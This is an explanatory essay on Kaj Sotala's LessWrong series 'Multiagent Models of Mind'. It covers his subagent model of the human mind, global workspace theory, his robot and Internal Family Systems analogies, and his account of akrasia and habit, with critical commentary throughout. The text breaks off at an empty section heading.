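# Kaj Sotala's "Multiagent Models of Mind": aims, structure and arguments

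## What Sotala set out to do, and what he means by a subagent

"Multiagent Models of Mind" is a series of 22 posts about how human minds work, which Kaj Sotala published on the internet forum LessWrong between January 2019 and December 2023. Its central idea is that a person is often easier to understand as many semi-independent subsystems, each with its own aims and its own picture of the world, than as a single agent with one set of beliefs and goals. Sotala draws on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation to develop this model, and uses it to explain ordinary experiences such as procrastinating, feeling torn over a decision, and holding on to a belief despite good reason to drop it.

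Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, founded LessWrong in 2009 for people who want to reason and decide better, according to Gasarch's *Review of The Engines of Cognition*. The forum's core texts are the "Sequences", hundreds of posts that Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 to 2009. *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* says that later posts often take their ideas for granted. Sotala had already written on LessWrong about inconsistency in the human mind in 2011, and he wrote the summary chapter for the book-length debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the future of AI. The Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering in the future, funded the series. The group, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists the first six posts among its own research as Sotala's *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019).

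### The case for a finer-grained model

Sotala gives his reasons in the opening post, *Sequence introduction*, of 7 January 2019. He starts from the way people usually think about themselves and each other, as agents who act on their beliefs to reach their goals. This works well much of the time. If you know a colleague wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen, you can guess where she is going.

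But Sotala calls the picture a leaky abstraction, a term from computer science. An abstraction hides details so that people can work with something simpler. It leaks when the hidden details cause behaviour that the simpler version doesn't predict. For example, a folder on a network drive looks like any other folder until the connection drops, and then the user needs to know something about networks.

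Sotala acknowledges that LessWrong readers had met the idea before. He points to Scott Alexander's posts about a "blue-minimizing robot", which shoots at whatever its camera registers as blue and so seems to have a goal, although it is only running a program. But he thinks the forum had not fully absorbed the lesson. If people are goal-directed agents who keep failing to reach their goals, the natural place to look for the fault is in their reasoning, and cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, are the obvious candidates. Sotala reads the Sequences as taking this approach. Yet in retrospect, he writes, understanding biases does not seem to make anyone substantially more effective, which he calls "the biggest flaw of the original Sequences". Merely knowing that this model of people sometimes fails does not help much either, so he proposes to describe the mechanisms beneath it.

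Sotala's argument here relies heavily on the claim about biases, but he cites no study for it and offers it as something that looks true in hindsight. Later research partly supports it. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for experiments that tested whether the benefits of bias training lasted at least two weeks or carried over to realistic situations outside the training. Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 qualified, and only one tested carry-over. Most found that training games still had an effect at the later test. But the reviewers found too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions, and they noted that just telling people about biases had already proved not to be enough.

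*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, points the same way. Across 54 randomised trials with almost 11,000 participants, training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). The effect is small, every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its own design, and it is not yet known whether the gains extend beyond the classroom.

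So a weaker form of Sotala's premise still holds. Nobody has shown that learning about biases helps people much in their lives, although that doesn't prove it fails to help. It is harder to get from this premise to his diagnosis that the agent model is to blame.

There are other explanations for why training might disappoint. Korteling and colleagues suggest that evolution "hard-wired" biases, which would make them difficult to train away whether or not the mind is made of subagents. Poor teaching is another possibility. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by two of the researchers behind the 2025 review, reports that games work better than lectures, and that students needed to make decisions and get immediate feedback on them. It compares lectures about biases to lectures about swimming for people who never enter the pool. Yudkowsky had already warned in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt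 People*, part of the Sequences, that a clever person who learns about biases can use them to dismiss any argument he dislikes.

None of these explanations requires subagents. A study that could favour Sotala's explanation over them would compare bias training with some method of working on inner conflict, and measure both by the same real-life results. Both reviews cover only bias training, so the opening argument is better read as a reason to try another model than as evidence that the model is right. The argument is also slightly unfair to the Sequences, given Yudkowsky's warning. LessWrong's index of posts on *Subagents* includes one he wrote in October 2008, "Which Parts Are 'Me'?"

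### What counts as an agent

The word "subagent" suggests a little person inside the head. Sotala means something much thinner. He borrows a technical definition from a post with the title "Subagents Are Not A Metaphor", on which an agent has these components:

- **Values.** These can be anything from a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, to preferences that shift with the wording of a question.
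- **A world-model.** In the simplest case this is just the current input from the senses, with no memory of anything earlier.
- **A search process.** This is a way of getting to an action. It could be a full decision theory, or a habit of picking from a fixed list whichever action past rewards have strengthened most. In the simplest case it is a lookup table that pairs each state of the world-model with an action, and the values then exist only as a pattern in the table.

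A thermostat meets this definition of an agent. Its world-model is the temperature reading. Its search process is a two-line table that turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Its value is the target temperature implicit in those lines. The definition comes with a note that the thermostat is literally an agent and that this result is intended. The usage also appears outside LessWrong. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, counts a thermostat as an agent with preferences embedded in it, and treats whether an agent has purposes as a modelling assumption.

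A subagent is a subsystem of a mind that is an agent in this thin sense: it tends to bring something about, registers some part of what is going on, and has some way of selecting an output. In his short definition for the Alignment Forum, Sotala gives the everyday version, in which one part of me wants X but another part of me wants Y. He adds that the parts may be rather passive, such as different sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time.

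Sotala keeps his definition broad so that readers can use a habit they already have. People readily take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and goals. They do this with each other all day, and they can do it with thermostats. If some parts of the mind literally fit the definition, a reader can replace the intuitive picture of one agent with an equally intuitive picture of several, without sacrificing accuracy. Sotala sees no deep divide between an agent and a set of rules. "It switches the heating on below 20 degrees" and "it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" describe the same device and predict the same behaviour.

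In the comments on the introduction, one reader objected that by this reasoning a falling rock could be said to "run" a program for gravity. The rock seems an unfair example, since it senses nothing and has no alternatives to select among. But the definition is still so broad that almost any brain circuit that responds to a signal qualifies as an agent, which makes the claim that a mind contains agents close to trivial. The substance of the theory therefore has to come from Sotala's further claims about how the subagents compete, block one another and cooperate.

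Sotala does not claim that people literally have multiple personalities. He expects the new model to be inaccurate in places too, and hopes only that a finer-grained simplification will be more accurate. Subagents need not be clever. When a reader complained that the word "subagent" makes simple mental habits sound like schemers, Sotala replied that he switches freely between describing things as subagents and as associated beliefs. He added that in some contexts he prefers "part", the therapists' word, because it sounds less strategic.

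### One agent or a parliament

Sotala makes his biggest concession in the sixth post, "Integrating disagreeing subagents" (May 2019), where he grants that many of his examples could equally be described as a single agent with conflicting beliefs. He discusses a toy model by another LessWrong writer, moridinamael, in which an agent has several goals, lists its possible moves, and makes the move that brings some goal closest to satisfaction. The competition between goals favours calling this several agents, but the goals only supply predictions about each move and a central mechanism chooses, which favours calling it one. Sotala thinks either reading is defensible.

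He then compares the mind to a parliament, an image he had already applied to ethics on his own blog in *The parliamentary model as the correct ethical model* (Sotala, 2017). Whether to treat a parliament as one agent or several hundred depends on the question. It is in one sense a single agent, because a voting system turns the members' votes into one decision. That description is enough for someone who only wants to know the current law, but someone trying to predict next month's vote should know the individual members, what they want, and who is making deals with whom.

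Sotala's rule of thumb is to speak of subagents in a mind when a person's goals interact in ways that are easier to follow if each is treated as having its own beliefs and aims. He illustrates this with an imaginary robot that can bake cookies, poke its finger at a hot stove, or daydream. One subagent, "cook", wants cookies; another, "masochist", wants the stove; and a third, "safety", wants only to avoid the stove, so at first it votes at random for baking or daydreaming. Because "cook" already votes for baking, "safety" defeats the stove more reliably when it votes for baking too than when it votes for daydreaming. Reinforcement, the strengthening of whatever has worked before, gradually turns the random vote into a steady vote for baking, and an onlooker could say that "safety" has formed an alliance with "cook".

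Sotala admits that a purely mechanical description of the robot gives the same predictions, but he finds it easier to reason about the robot as an alliance of subagents. If the two descriptions always predict the same behaviour, no experiment could favour subagents over one agent with conflicting beliefs, and the choice comes down to convenience. The LessWrong commenter PJ Eby later pressed this point, arguing that "parts" are redundant. An experiment could, however, count against Sotala's real target, the agent of the opening post whose beliefs and goals all fit together.

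### Forerunners and the plan of the series

The idea that the mind is made of many parts is much older than these posts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, proposed a well-known version in *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which many simple processes together make up an intelligence that none of them has alone. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) still cites Minsky for the proposal that AI systems should include several independent simple components.

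On LessWrong, Wei Dai posted a "master-slave model" of human preferences in December 2009. Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, expanded it into a theory of a conscious and an unconscious mind, in which conscious reasons often justify, after the fact, what selfish unconscious processes have already settled. *Akrasia as a collective action problem*, another early post, divides a woman named Maud into separate selves by time of day. BedtimeMaud sets the alarm for six, but MorningMaud hits the snooze button because she would bear the whole burden of getting up while the later Mauds enjoy the benefit. Sotala's own "Consistently Inconsistent" followed in August 2011. His series is more ambitious than these posts because he tries to explain what the subsystems might be in the brain and how information passes between them.

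The index of *Multiagent Models of Mind* lists the posts in the following order. The grouping by subject is approximate, and most of the dates come from the *Subagents* listing.

| Posts | Subject | What they cover | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | The case against the single-agent model | January 2019 |
| 2 | Neuroscience | Summary of the book *Consciousness and the Brain* | January 2019 |
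| 3–4 | Therapy and introspection | Internal Family Systems, a therapy that works with "parts"; mistaking a part's view for one's own | January–March 2019 |
| 5–7 | Akrasia and conflict | Acting against one's better judgement; resolving inner disagreement; how thoughts get selected | March–August 2019 |
| 8–10 | Trauma, reasoning and belief change | Trauma; deliberate thinking; summary of the book *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* | August–October 2019 |
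| 11–17 | Meditation and the self | A mechanism for meditation, then six posts on insight meditation, craving, the self and impermanence | November 2019–June 2020 |
| 18–22 | Later additions | Beliefs as emotional strategies; a fresh look at "parts"; Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well); romance; AI takeover | to December 2023 |

Half of the series appeared in 2019. Sotala put the neuroscience first to provide some grounding for the more speculative material. Most of the later posts rely on one idea from it, the global workspace, which is a brain-wide store through which subsystems share information. Meditation eventually took up seven posts, nearly a third of the series.

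Under the heading "Farther out", the *Sequence introduction* outlines a planned part on the game theory of rationality and cooperation, but the finished index has no such post. The outline starts from self-deception, where some subagents treat a belief as dangerous to hold or express and so work to keep it out of awareness. The danger may be political, or it may be personal, as when someone who prides himself on being good at something explains away evidence that he got it wrong.

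Sotala thought this made the problem social as well as private. People can examine such beliefs only in a community where it is safe to hold them, and a community becomes safe only once its members have dealt with the subagents that make them attack anyone with the "wrong" beliefs. The missing part would also have partly filled the gap in the opening argument, because it offers a subagent-based reason why a person could know all about biases and still believe something false.

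## How competing subsystems could produce one mind

A theory that divides the mind into many subagents has to explain why a person usually feels like one agent and how the subsystems control a single body. Sotala starts from the global workspace, an idea he takes from neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's book *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014).

### One item at a time

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the workspace in 1988. In his theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work quickly, in parallel and mostly without awareness. They share information through the workspace, which holds one item at a time. The brain broadcasts that item to all the processors, so any of them can use it. If a friend's voice turns angry, the sound can reach the systems that choose your words, search your memory and detect threats.

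Dehaene and his colleagues worked out how neurons might do this. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) restate the theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a language model. They hold that being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace. When a stimulus becomes conscious, they write, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself after about a quarter of a second, rather than rising smoothly, and settles into a sustained state across the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and many connected circuits. They call this ignition. A stimulus too weak to reach awareness sets off only a small wave that soon fades. The workspace is also a bottleneck, which is why people absorbed in one task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

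Sotala takes the one-item limit as a working assumption. In *How many minds do you have?*, a 2022 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he accepted the host's comparison of the workspace to a spotlight that subagents compete to fill. He called the limit the standard interpretation, but said there is some debate about it and about what counts as one thing.

### How the theory has fared

In 2025, six years after Sotala built on the workspace theory, the Cogitate Consortium published a demanding test of it in *Nature*, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The rival theory, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters place consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed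 in advance what each predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, all clearly visible, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. fMRI scanners recorded 120 of them, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Varying the durations helped to distinguish the theories. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, with the information held in between without ongoing activity. Their rivals predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture stayed on the screen.

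The results challenged both theories, and Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. The first prefrontal burst appeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the predicted pair of bursts. Using signals from the prefrontal electrodes, a computer could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with more than 95% using signals from further back. It could not detect from the prefrontal signals which particular face or object the person was seeing, and it found only weak and doubtful signs of which way a face was turned. Integrated information theory's prediction about duration held, but the back of the brain did not show the sustained synchrony that the theory's supporters expected.

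In *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, defenders of the workspace stress that the first burst came when predicted, even for pictures irrelevant to the task. They also object that an experiment with only visible pictures cannot test the theory's central claim, which is about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This objection is fair but does not explain the missing second burst. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human skull, likewise finds mostly brief frontal activity when a stimulus appears and only anecdotal evidence of a response when it ends. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a further test in monkeys and mice.

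Most of this doesn't affect Sotala's model. Ferrante and colleagues tested where and when the workspace should show up in the brain, and they acknowledge that the underlying computational idea is hard to test directly. Sotala needs only that idea, which is that many systems compete to put things into a narrow shared channel. The channel could run through any part of the brain. The missing detail in the prefrontal cortex poses more of a problem for his model. Ferrante and colleagues ask whether that region broadcasts only part of what people experience, perhaps categories but not particulars. If so, what a person is conscious of may differ from what the subsystems share, and Sotala treats the two as roughly the same.

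### A robot that avoids catastrophes

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, the third post, Sotala imagines designing a robot around such a workspace. The robot has to learn by trying things out in the real world, where one bad mistake could destroy it.

Sotala begins with distress sensors. One system detects physical damage and another detects a low battery, and either can send a negative signal into the workspace. If the distress passes a threshold, the robot treats the situation as a catastrophe, abandons its other tasks and gets out. It saves a memory of the situation and what led up to it in a separate store where nothing will overwrite it. He borrows this store from Lipton and colleagues, who proposed it in 2016 so that a learning system would not forget its near misses and repeat them.

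Afterwards the robot replays the memory in its workspace and uses it to train a fear model, which learns the warning signs. The fear model can be crude, and Sotala compares it to Little Albert, a baby who came to fear furry things in general after researchers frightened him with a loud noise whenever he saw a rat. Because the robot also imagines its plans in the workspace, the fear model reacts to the thought of poking a hot stove as well as to the sight of one.

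But some dangers move around, such as Sotala's example of a crowd of protesters who have lost their jobs to robots and want revenge. By the time the fear model recognises them, the robot is already in trouble. So he gives each fear model a manager, which learns what tends to trigger the fear and blocks actions likely to lead to it. The fear model recognises protesters by their clothes, and the manager keeps the robot away from their headquarters. If the fear is triggered anyway, a firefighter takes over, and its only job is to end the emergency.

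The last two components are a default planner and a self-narrative agent. The planner proposes whatever it expects to bring the most reward, but it has little voting power. The self-narrative agent watches what the robot does and records it as the behaviour of one individual, in terms such as "I, Robby the Robot, made breakfast".

### Voting, and why alliances pay

Subagents act by submitting mental objects, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to cook, to the workspace. Subagents that submit the same object are voting for it. At each step the system draws one object at random, with a probability proportional to its votes. The motor system carries out a physical action only after the intention has stayed in the workspace for several steps. During those steps, any subagent that objects can try to get a different object selected.

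Invented numbers can illustrate how much "safety" gains from its alliance with "cook" in the cookie-baking robot. Suppose "cook" casts 2 votes for baking, "masochist" casts 3 for poking the stove, and "safety" has 5 votes to place. The first option to come up three times in a row wins.

If "safety" abstains, "poke" has a 60% chance at each draw and wins 73% of the time, so "safety" should clearly vote for something. Which option it backs also matters. "Poke" wins only about 11% of the time if "safety" backs "cook", but about 20% if it backs "daydream", even though "poke" has 3 of the 10 votes, or a 30% chance per draw, in both cases.

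The difference comes from the persistence rule. Three pokes in a row have a 2.7% chance on any three given draws, wherever "safety" puts its votes. What changes is how soon something else finishes first. With 7 votes, "cook" has a 34% chance of coming up on three given draws in a row, while "daydream", with 5, has only 12.5%. Without the rule the advantage disappears, and the more draws an action needs, the greater the relative advantage becomes:

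| Draws in a row needed | "Poke" wins if "safety" backs "cook" | "Poke" wins if "safety" backs "daydream" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 26% |
| 3 | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 9% |

These figures assume that three daydreams in a row settle the decision. If daydreaming only postpones it, "poke" eventually wins 75% of the time, and "safety" has even more reason to vote for baking. "Cook" also gains, with its chance of winning under the three-draw rule rising from 7% to 89%.

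### What follows from the design

Subagents can see only what reaches the workspace, not each other. Sotala uses this to explain why we feel like one person. The self-narrative agent sees an intention and then an action, but not which subagents supported what, so the simplest story is that a single "I" wanted something and did it.

A manager can stay hidden for the same reason. It can steer Robby away from a task without openly forbidding it, by voting for other options, so that Robby keeps forgetting the task or finds that a good idea has mysteriously become boring. The self-narrative agent then reports that Robby is a bit forgetful. This explanation is neat, but it makes managers hard to detect, because boredom caused by a manager would feel just like ordinary boredom.

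The design also has a serious flaw, because managers and firefighters succeed when the fear model goes quiet, even if the robot is still in danger. A manager may block all thoughts of the protesters' headquarters because they set off the alarm, which leaves the robot unable to plan sensibly about the place. A firefighter may distract the robot from its fear with something engrossing. In Sotala's example, the robot flees the stove before making breakfast and calms itself by looking at pictures of beautiful naked robots. This triggers a second fear, of never getting anything done, and a second firefighter suppresses it by keeping the robot's attention on the pictures. Once the fear of the stove has faded, the first firefighter switches off. Without its help, the second can't keep the robot's attention on the pictures, and the robot rushes back to the kitchen, where the stove frightens it again.

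Sotala's dry remark that it's a good thing no real minds are built this way works because the robot's behaviour is so familiar, but familiarity is weak evidence that minds have this design. He says he simplified the story on purpose, to show that something like this design could be true, not that it is. He also claims that such subagents "might easily emerge" from basic principles of machine learning. The story doesn't quite show that, because the designer adds the managers and firefighters. Sotala concedes that the robot would in theory learn to avoid danger through ordinary trial and error, without managers, but too slowly. This gives a reason why evolution might have favoured such parts, but it doesn't show that learning produces them.

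### From the robot to Internal Family Systems

Sotala chose the names of the robot's parts to lead up to Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy developed by Richard Schwartz. He had looked up IFS more than once over the years and dismissed it as nonsense, but changed his mind after another technique for inner conflict led him to experiences that IFS described.

In IFS, an exile is a part that holds a painful memory and stays shut out of consciousness. It corresponds to the robot's stored catastrophe and the fear attached to it. Managers try to keep the exile from surfacing, and firefighters suppress or drown out the pain once it has surfaced; together they are known as protectors. Suppose a man carries an exile from past romantic rejections. A manager may keep him from asking anyone out, and if he does ask and gets turned down, a firefighter may send him to the bar. The therapist,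 or the man himself, talks to the protectors until they allow access to the exile, and then shows the exile that he can now cope with what once overwhelmed him. (Whether this works as therapy is a separate question.)

Sotala keeps Schwartz's parts but explains their origin differently. In IFS, parts split off to protect the rest of the mind from damage. Sotala thought this made no evolutionary sense, because a terrible experience is information, not an injury to the brain. On his account, the mind keeps the memory apart to preserve it, and over a lifetime it accumulates only a longer list of situations to avoid. The list needs revising because an adult can handle many things that a child cannot.

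IFS practitioners often treat parts as small characters with names, faces and opinions, but Sotala describes his own as "bodily sensations and shards of desire" and says the method works well for him anyway. He suspects that a self-narrative agent is more likely to give up the story of a single self when the system keeps behaving in contradictory ways. But he admits that this can't fully explain the difference, since he has had plenty of inner conflict without ever hearing voices. He suggests that some people may represent their parts with the same machinery they use for understanding other people.

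Sotala had the most trouble with the Self. Schwartz teaches that beneath the parts everyone has a true self, marked by calmness, curiosity, compassion and five other qualities beginning with C. In a model built on subagents, this seems to reintroduce the single agent. Sotala therefore treats the Self as a state of the whole system, in which no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes. In his account, exiles and protectors are emergency overrides, and when all of them are off, the mind returns to its default. He finds some support in the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's 1998 proposal that positive emotions encourage people to play, explore and make friends, which is sensible behaviour when nothing threatens them.

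Sotala's version of the Self is clearly better than an inner spirit, but it risks being circular. People reach the Self by setting aside one part after another until they can find no more. If someone does this and still feels anxious, an IFS practitioner will conclude that a part is still active, so no one could ever find a Self that lacked calm. To test Sotala's version, researchers would need a way to tell that the overrides are off without relying on the pleasant qualities themselves.

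### Blending

Setting a part aside means unblending from it. A person is blended with a subagent when he takes its output for his own view or for fact. When he is angry at a friend, for example, the thought "my friend is a horrible person" feels like something he has found out.

Sotala explains the mechanism in *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending* (March 2019), again using a robot as the example. If the robot's workspace contains "it's raining outside", every subsystem treats the rain as a fact. If it instead contains "sensor 62 is reporting that it's raining outside", a subagent that knows about sensors can add that sensor 62 is right only 38% of the time, and another can combine the two and conclude that there is a 38% chance of rain. (Strictly, the chance also depends on how often it rains.) The content is the same in both cases, but labelling it with its source lets other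 subagents question it.

Unblending adds the same kind of label to thoughts and feelings, so that "I am a bad person" becomes "a moment ago there was the thought that I am a bad person". An IFS client can get a similar effect by picturing the part as a figure some distance away. Sotala also describes a halfway state, in which someone knows his anger is unfair but still snaps at his friend because enough of his thoughts remain unlabelled.

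The labels require a subagent that keeps track of what has recently been in the workspace. Sotala uses this idea to answer the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who denies that there is a stream of consciousness. She had her students ask themselves many times a day whether they were conscious, and they became less and less sure that they had been conscious a moment earlier. Sotala replies that people can be aware of something without being aware that they were aware of it. If no subagent records a thought, it is lost when the next one arrives. This would explain the students' doubts, but so would Blackmore's account. Sotala prefers his own because experiments seem to him to show that something in the mind holds about one item at a time.

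### Thinking in steps

The subagents described so far mostly push for things and block each other, but a mind also has to reason. In *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots* (August 2019), Sotala follows Dehaene in treating the mind as a production system, a set of if-then rules that share a memory. When the contents of that memory match a rule's "if", the rule can fire and change them, which may set off another rule.

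In Sotala's account, a subagent can be as simple as a rule for one step of a calculation. Few people know 12 × 13 by heart, but most can work it out through steps they do know. One rule responds to a hard multiplication by splitting it into 10 × 13 and 2 × 13. Another supplies 130, which has to stay in working memory while a third supplies 26. An addition rule then combines them into 156. None of these rules can multiply 12 by 13 on its own, and the skill lies in the order in which they fire.

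The rules are hard to reconcile with the voting robot. If each of the five steps in a mental sum had a 70% chance of winning its draw, all five would come up in sequence only 17% of the time, so people would usually get it wrong. Either the votes are very one-sided when a person concentrates, or the lottery describes orderly thought poorly.

Sotala's *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* (September 2019) applies the idea to the best-known division in the psychology of reasoning. Keith Stanovich coined the terms System 1, for fast and intuitive thinking, and System 2, for slow and deliberate thinking, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous. Stanovich later abandoned them because they suggest two separate systems. He and Jonathan Evans now speak of two types of processing. They define Type 2 as processing that uses working memory to reason about hypothetical situations, and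 Type 1 as everything else. The other traits that people associate with each type do not reliably go together. A skilled typist, for instance, types intentionally but without conscious attention.

Sotala concludes that deliberate thought is largely a chain of Type 1 steps whose intermediate results pass through working memory. To show that arithmetic is not a special case, he breaks down the first ten examples of System 2 thinking in Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. To count the letter "a" on a page, for example, you keep your attention on the text, recognise each "a" automatically, and add one to a number held in memory. The breakdowns come from introspection, and he admits he isn't sure what happens in one of the ten, searching memory to identify a surprising sound. The conclusion is also partly true by definition, because any step that doesn't use working memory counts as Type 1.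 The substantial claim is that working memory can do nothing alone, so there is no separate reasoner above the subagents.

Neither type is therefore the rational one. Slow thinking corrects a bias only if the person has learned a rule for correcting it, and people can learn bad rules as thoroughly as good ones. Even a good rule does nothing until a fast, automatic process recognises when to use it. If Sotala is right, a course on biases could teach every rule correctly and still change little, because its students would not notice when the rules applied in daily life.

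## Weakness of will, inner conflict and how minds change

People also fail to do things they know they should do. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement. A theory of many subagents may seem to explain it too easily, because with nobody in charge it is hard to see how anyone manages even simple tasks. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (March 2019), Sotala therefore asks how a collection of subagents with different goals manages to behave sensibly as often as it does.

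Voting alone doesn't guarantee consistent preferences. Suppose one subagent ranks work above rest above play, a second ranks rest above play above work, and a third ranks play above work above rest. Two of the three prefer work to rest, two prefer rest to play, and two prefer play to work, so majority voting would give the person circular preferences. Yet Sotala points out that the typical adult in a developed country survives until their body gives out and usually raises some children.

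Sotala uses coherence to mean, roughly, that someone who becomes aware of a better strategy for reaching his goals will switch to it. A person who does his chores in a slow order because he doesn't know a faster one isn't incoherent, and if someone shows him the faster order, he will probably just say "oh" and adopt it. The puzzling cases are those in which someone sees that his behaviour makes no sense and carries on anyway.

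According to Sotala, people can change a behaviour when the mind as a whole judges the new behaviour likely enough to be better, when no heavily weighted subagent blocks it as dangerous, and when they have enough slack in their lives to evaluate anything new. He sums this up by calling akrasia "subagent disagreement about what to do". The third condition doesn't fit this summary well, since an exhausted person with no time to try anything may have no inner disagreement.

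### Protectors on top of protectors

In Sotala's model, protectors can overrule the ordinary planner. Behaviour that looks irrational to the planner may still be coherent for the whole system if the danger is real. But sometimes the protector's tactic causes harm. The planner might eventually find a way round it, but waiting could be dangerous, so the mind adds a second protector to deal with the damage from the first.

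Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people or refuse them anything. One protector makes him say yes, and as an adult he agrees to so much that he has no time for himself. Because saying no still feels unsafe, a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask. When some requests reach him anyway, a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him a socially acceptable excuse for breaking promises he meant to keep. Eventually people learn not to ask him for anything important.

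Sotala thinks most people's stacks of protectors work tolerably well but cause a few minor neuroses. They work badly in very stressful surroundings, where almost any mistake is punished, or when a person's life changes so much that the old defences no longer suit it. Then one protector sets off another until the person can no longer plan.

The story presents Eric's depression as useful. Readers should be a little suspicious of this, because in hindsight it is easy to find some benefit in almost any symptom.

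### Bids and habits

Some stubborn behaviours are just habits. To explain them, Sotala turns to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. He follows a model by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others, in which different brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against an action. A strong bid leads the basal ganglia to inhibit the competing systems, which weakens their bids further, until one action dominates. Sotala imagines a diner in Jurassic Park. While he eats, his hunger system is winning and keeps his threat system quiet. When two velociraptors charge in through the window, the threat system's bid surges, the inhibition reverses, and he jumps up and runs. (It doesn't help.)

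Each bid's weight also depends on how important that system's concerns are at the time. Sotala compares the result to an expected-utility calculation, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. In an invented example, a protector predicts a 10% chance of disaster and its bid has a weight of 100, while a planner predicts a 90% chance of a benefit and its bid has a weight of 5. The protector outbids the planner by 10 to 4.5.

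Sotala applies this to the habit of checking a phone when bored. Letting the mind wander might be more valuable, but the phone is interesting often enough to keep the habit strong. Someone who wants to replace the habit, say by smiling and attending to pleasant sensations in the body, first has to notice the urge, which can take weeks of practice. Noticing it lets a goal-directed system bid for the new response. If that response feels better, reinforcement strengthens the bids for it until it wins without help. Vividly imagining the outcome can add support from other systems, but only as far as the person believes in it.

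Circumstances also affect whether people act out of habit. A 2010 review by Redgrave and colleagues, which Sotala quotes at length, distinguishes two kinds of control. Goal-directed control is slow and compares predicted outcomes, while habitual control is fast and responds to cues. Long repetition, predictable surroundings and stress favour habit. An experienced driver can steer habitually while chatting, but goal-directed control has to take over if someone steps into the road. The review also describes a model by Daw and colleagues in which control goes to whichever system currently makes the more accurate predictions.

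Sotala uses this to explain why some changes are hard. He finds he can drop even entrenched habits fairly quickly when the alternative is clearly better, but the difficult cases involve uncertainty. Unhealthy food has tasted good every time, for example, while its harm is something a person has only read about. A distant reward may never arrive. Checking the phone usually wastes time, but it occasionally turns up a valuable idea, and it is an excellent escape from uncomfortable thoughts. In such cases the brain repeats what has worked before. He concludes that we fail to change "because we don't know that such a change would be a good idea".

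To explain why a person can't just order himself to work, Sotala quotes Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Minsky once kept himself awake over a boring problem by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, although Challenger had never cared about that sort of problem. In Minsky's terms, Work couldn't switch off Sleep directly, so it used a fantasy to arouse Anger. He thought evolution had removed such direct control because a species that could turn off hunger or pain at will would soon die out.

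### What would count against the thesis

The thesis may fit any outcome, in which case it only redescribes what the person did. If someone fails to change, Sotala can say that the system as a whole still preferred the old behaviour, and if they succeed, that it preferred the new one. Failing to find a protector doesn't count against the thesis either, because protectors can stay hidden.

Sotala's account would be easier to test if researchers measured people's doubts separately from their behaviour. It predicts that people will find a change easier if they are more confident that it will benefit them, or if they quickly get proof that it does. If someone had no doubts beforehand, enjoyed the new behaviour every time and had plenty of leisure, but still kept going back to the old behaviour for months, that would count against the account, unless Sotala appealed to another hidden protector.

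Habits may be a counterexample. According to a review Sotala quotes, rats under chronic stress become insensitive to changes in the value of an outcome. A rat that keeps working for food it no longer wants doesn't do so because it expects the food to be good. Sotala can still call its habit a subagent, because his definition of an agent covers a simple lookup table. But then "disagreement" means only that two circuits prompt different actions, which doesn't imply that the animal, or a person in the same position, is unsure what would be best.

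Alexander writes in a passage from his blog Astral Codex Ten, preserved on an archive page titled *Kaj Sotala*, that reconciling subagents works much better in therapy books than in real life. He gives the example of a student whose wish to be a musician sabotages his studies for a medical career. He also asks what childhood trauma made his own subagents "so averse to doing dishes". Sotala could reply that subagents can disagree without any trauma, because a task is dull and an alternative is more rewarding, but this adds little to the observation that people dislike washing up.

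### Why each side interrupts the other

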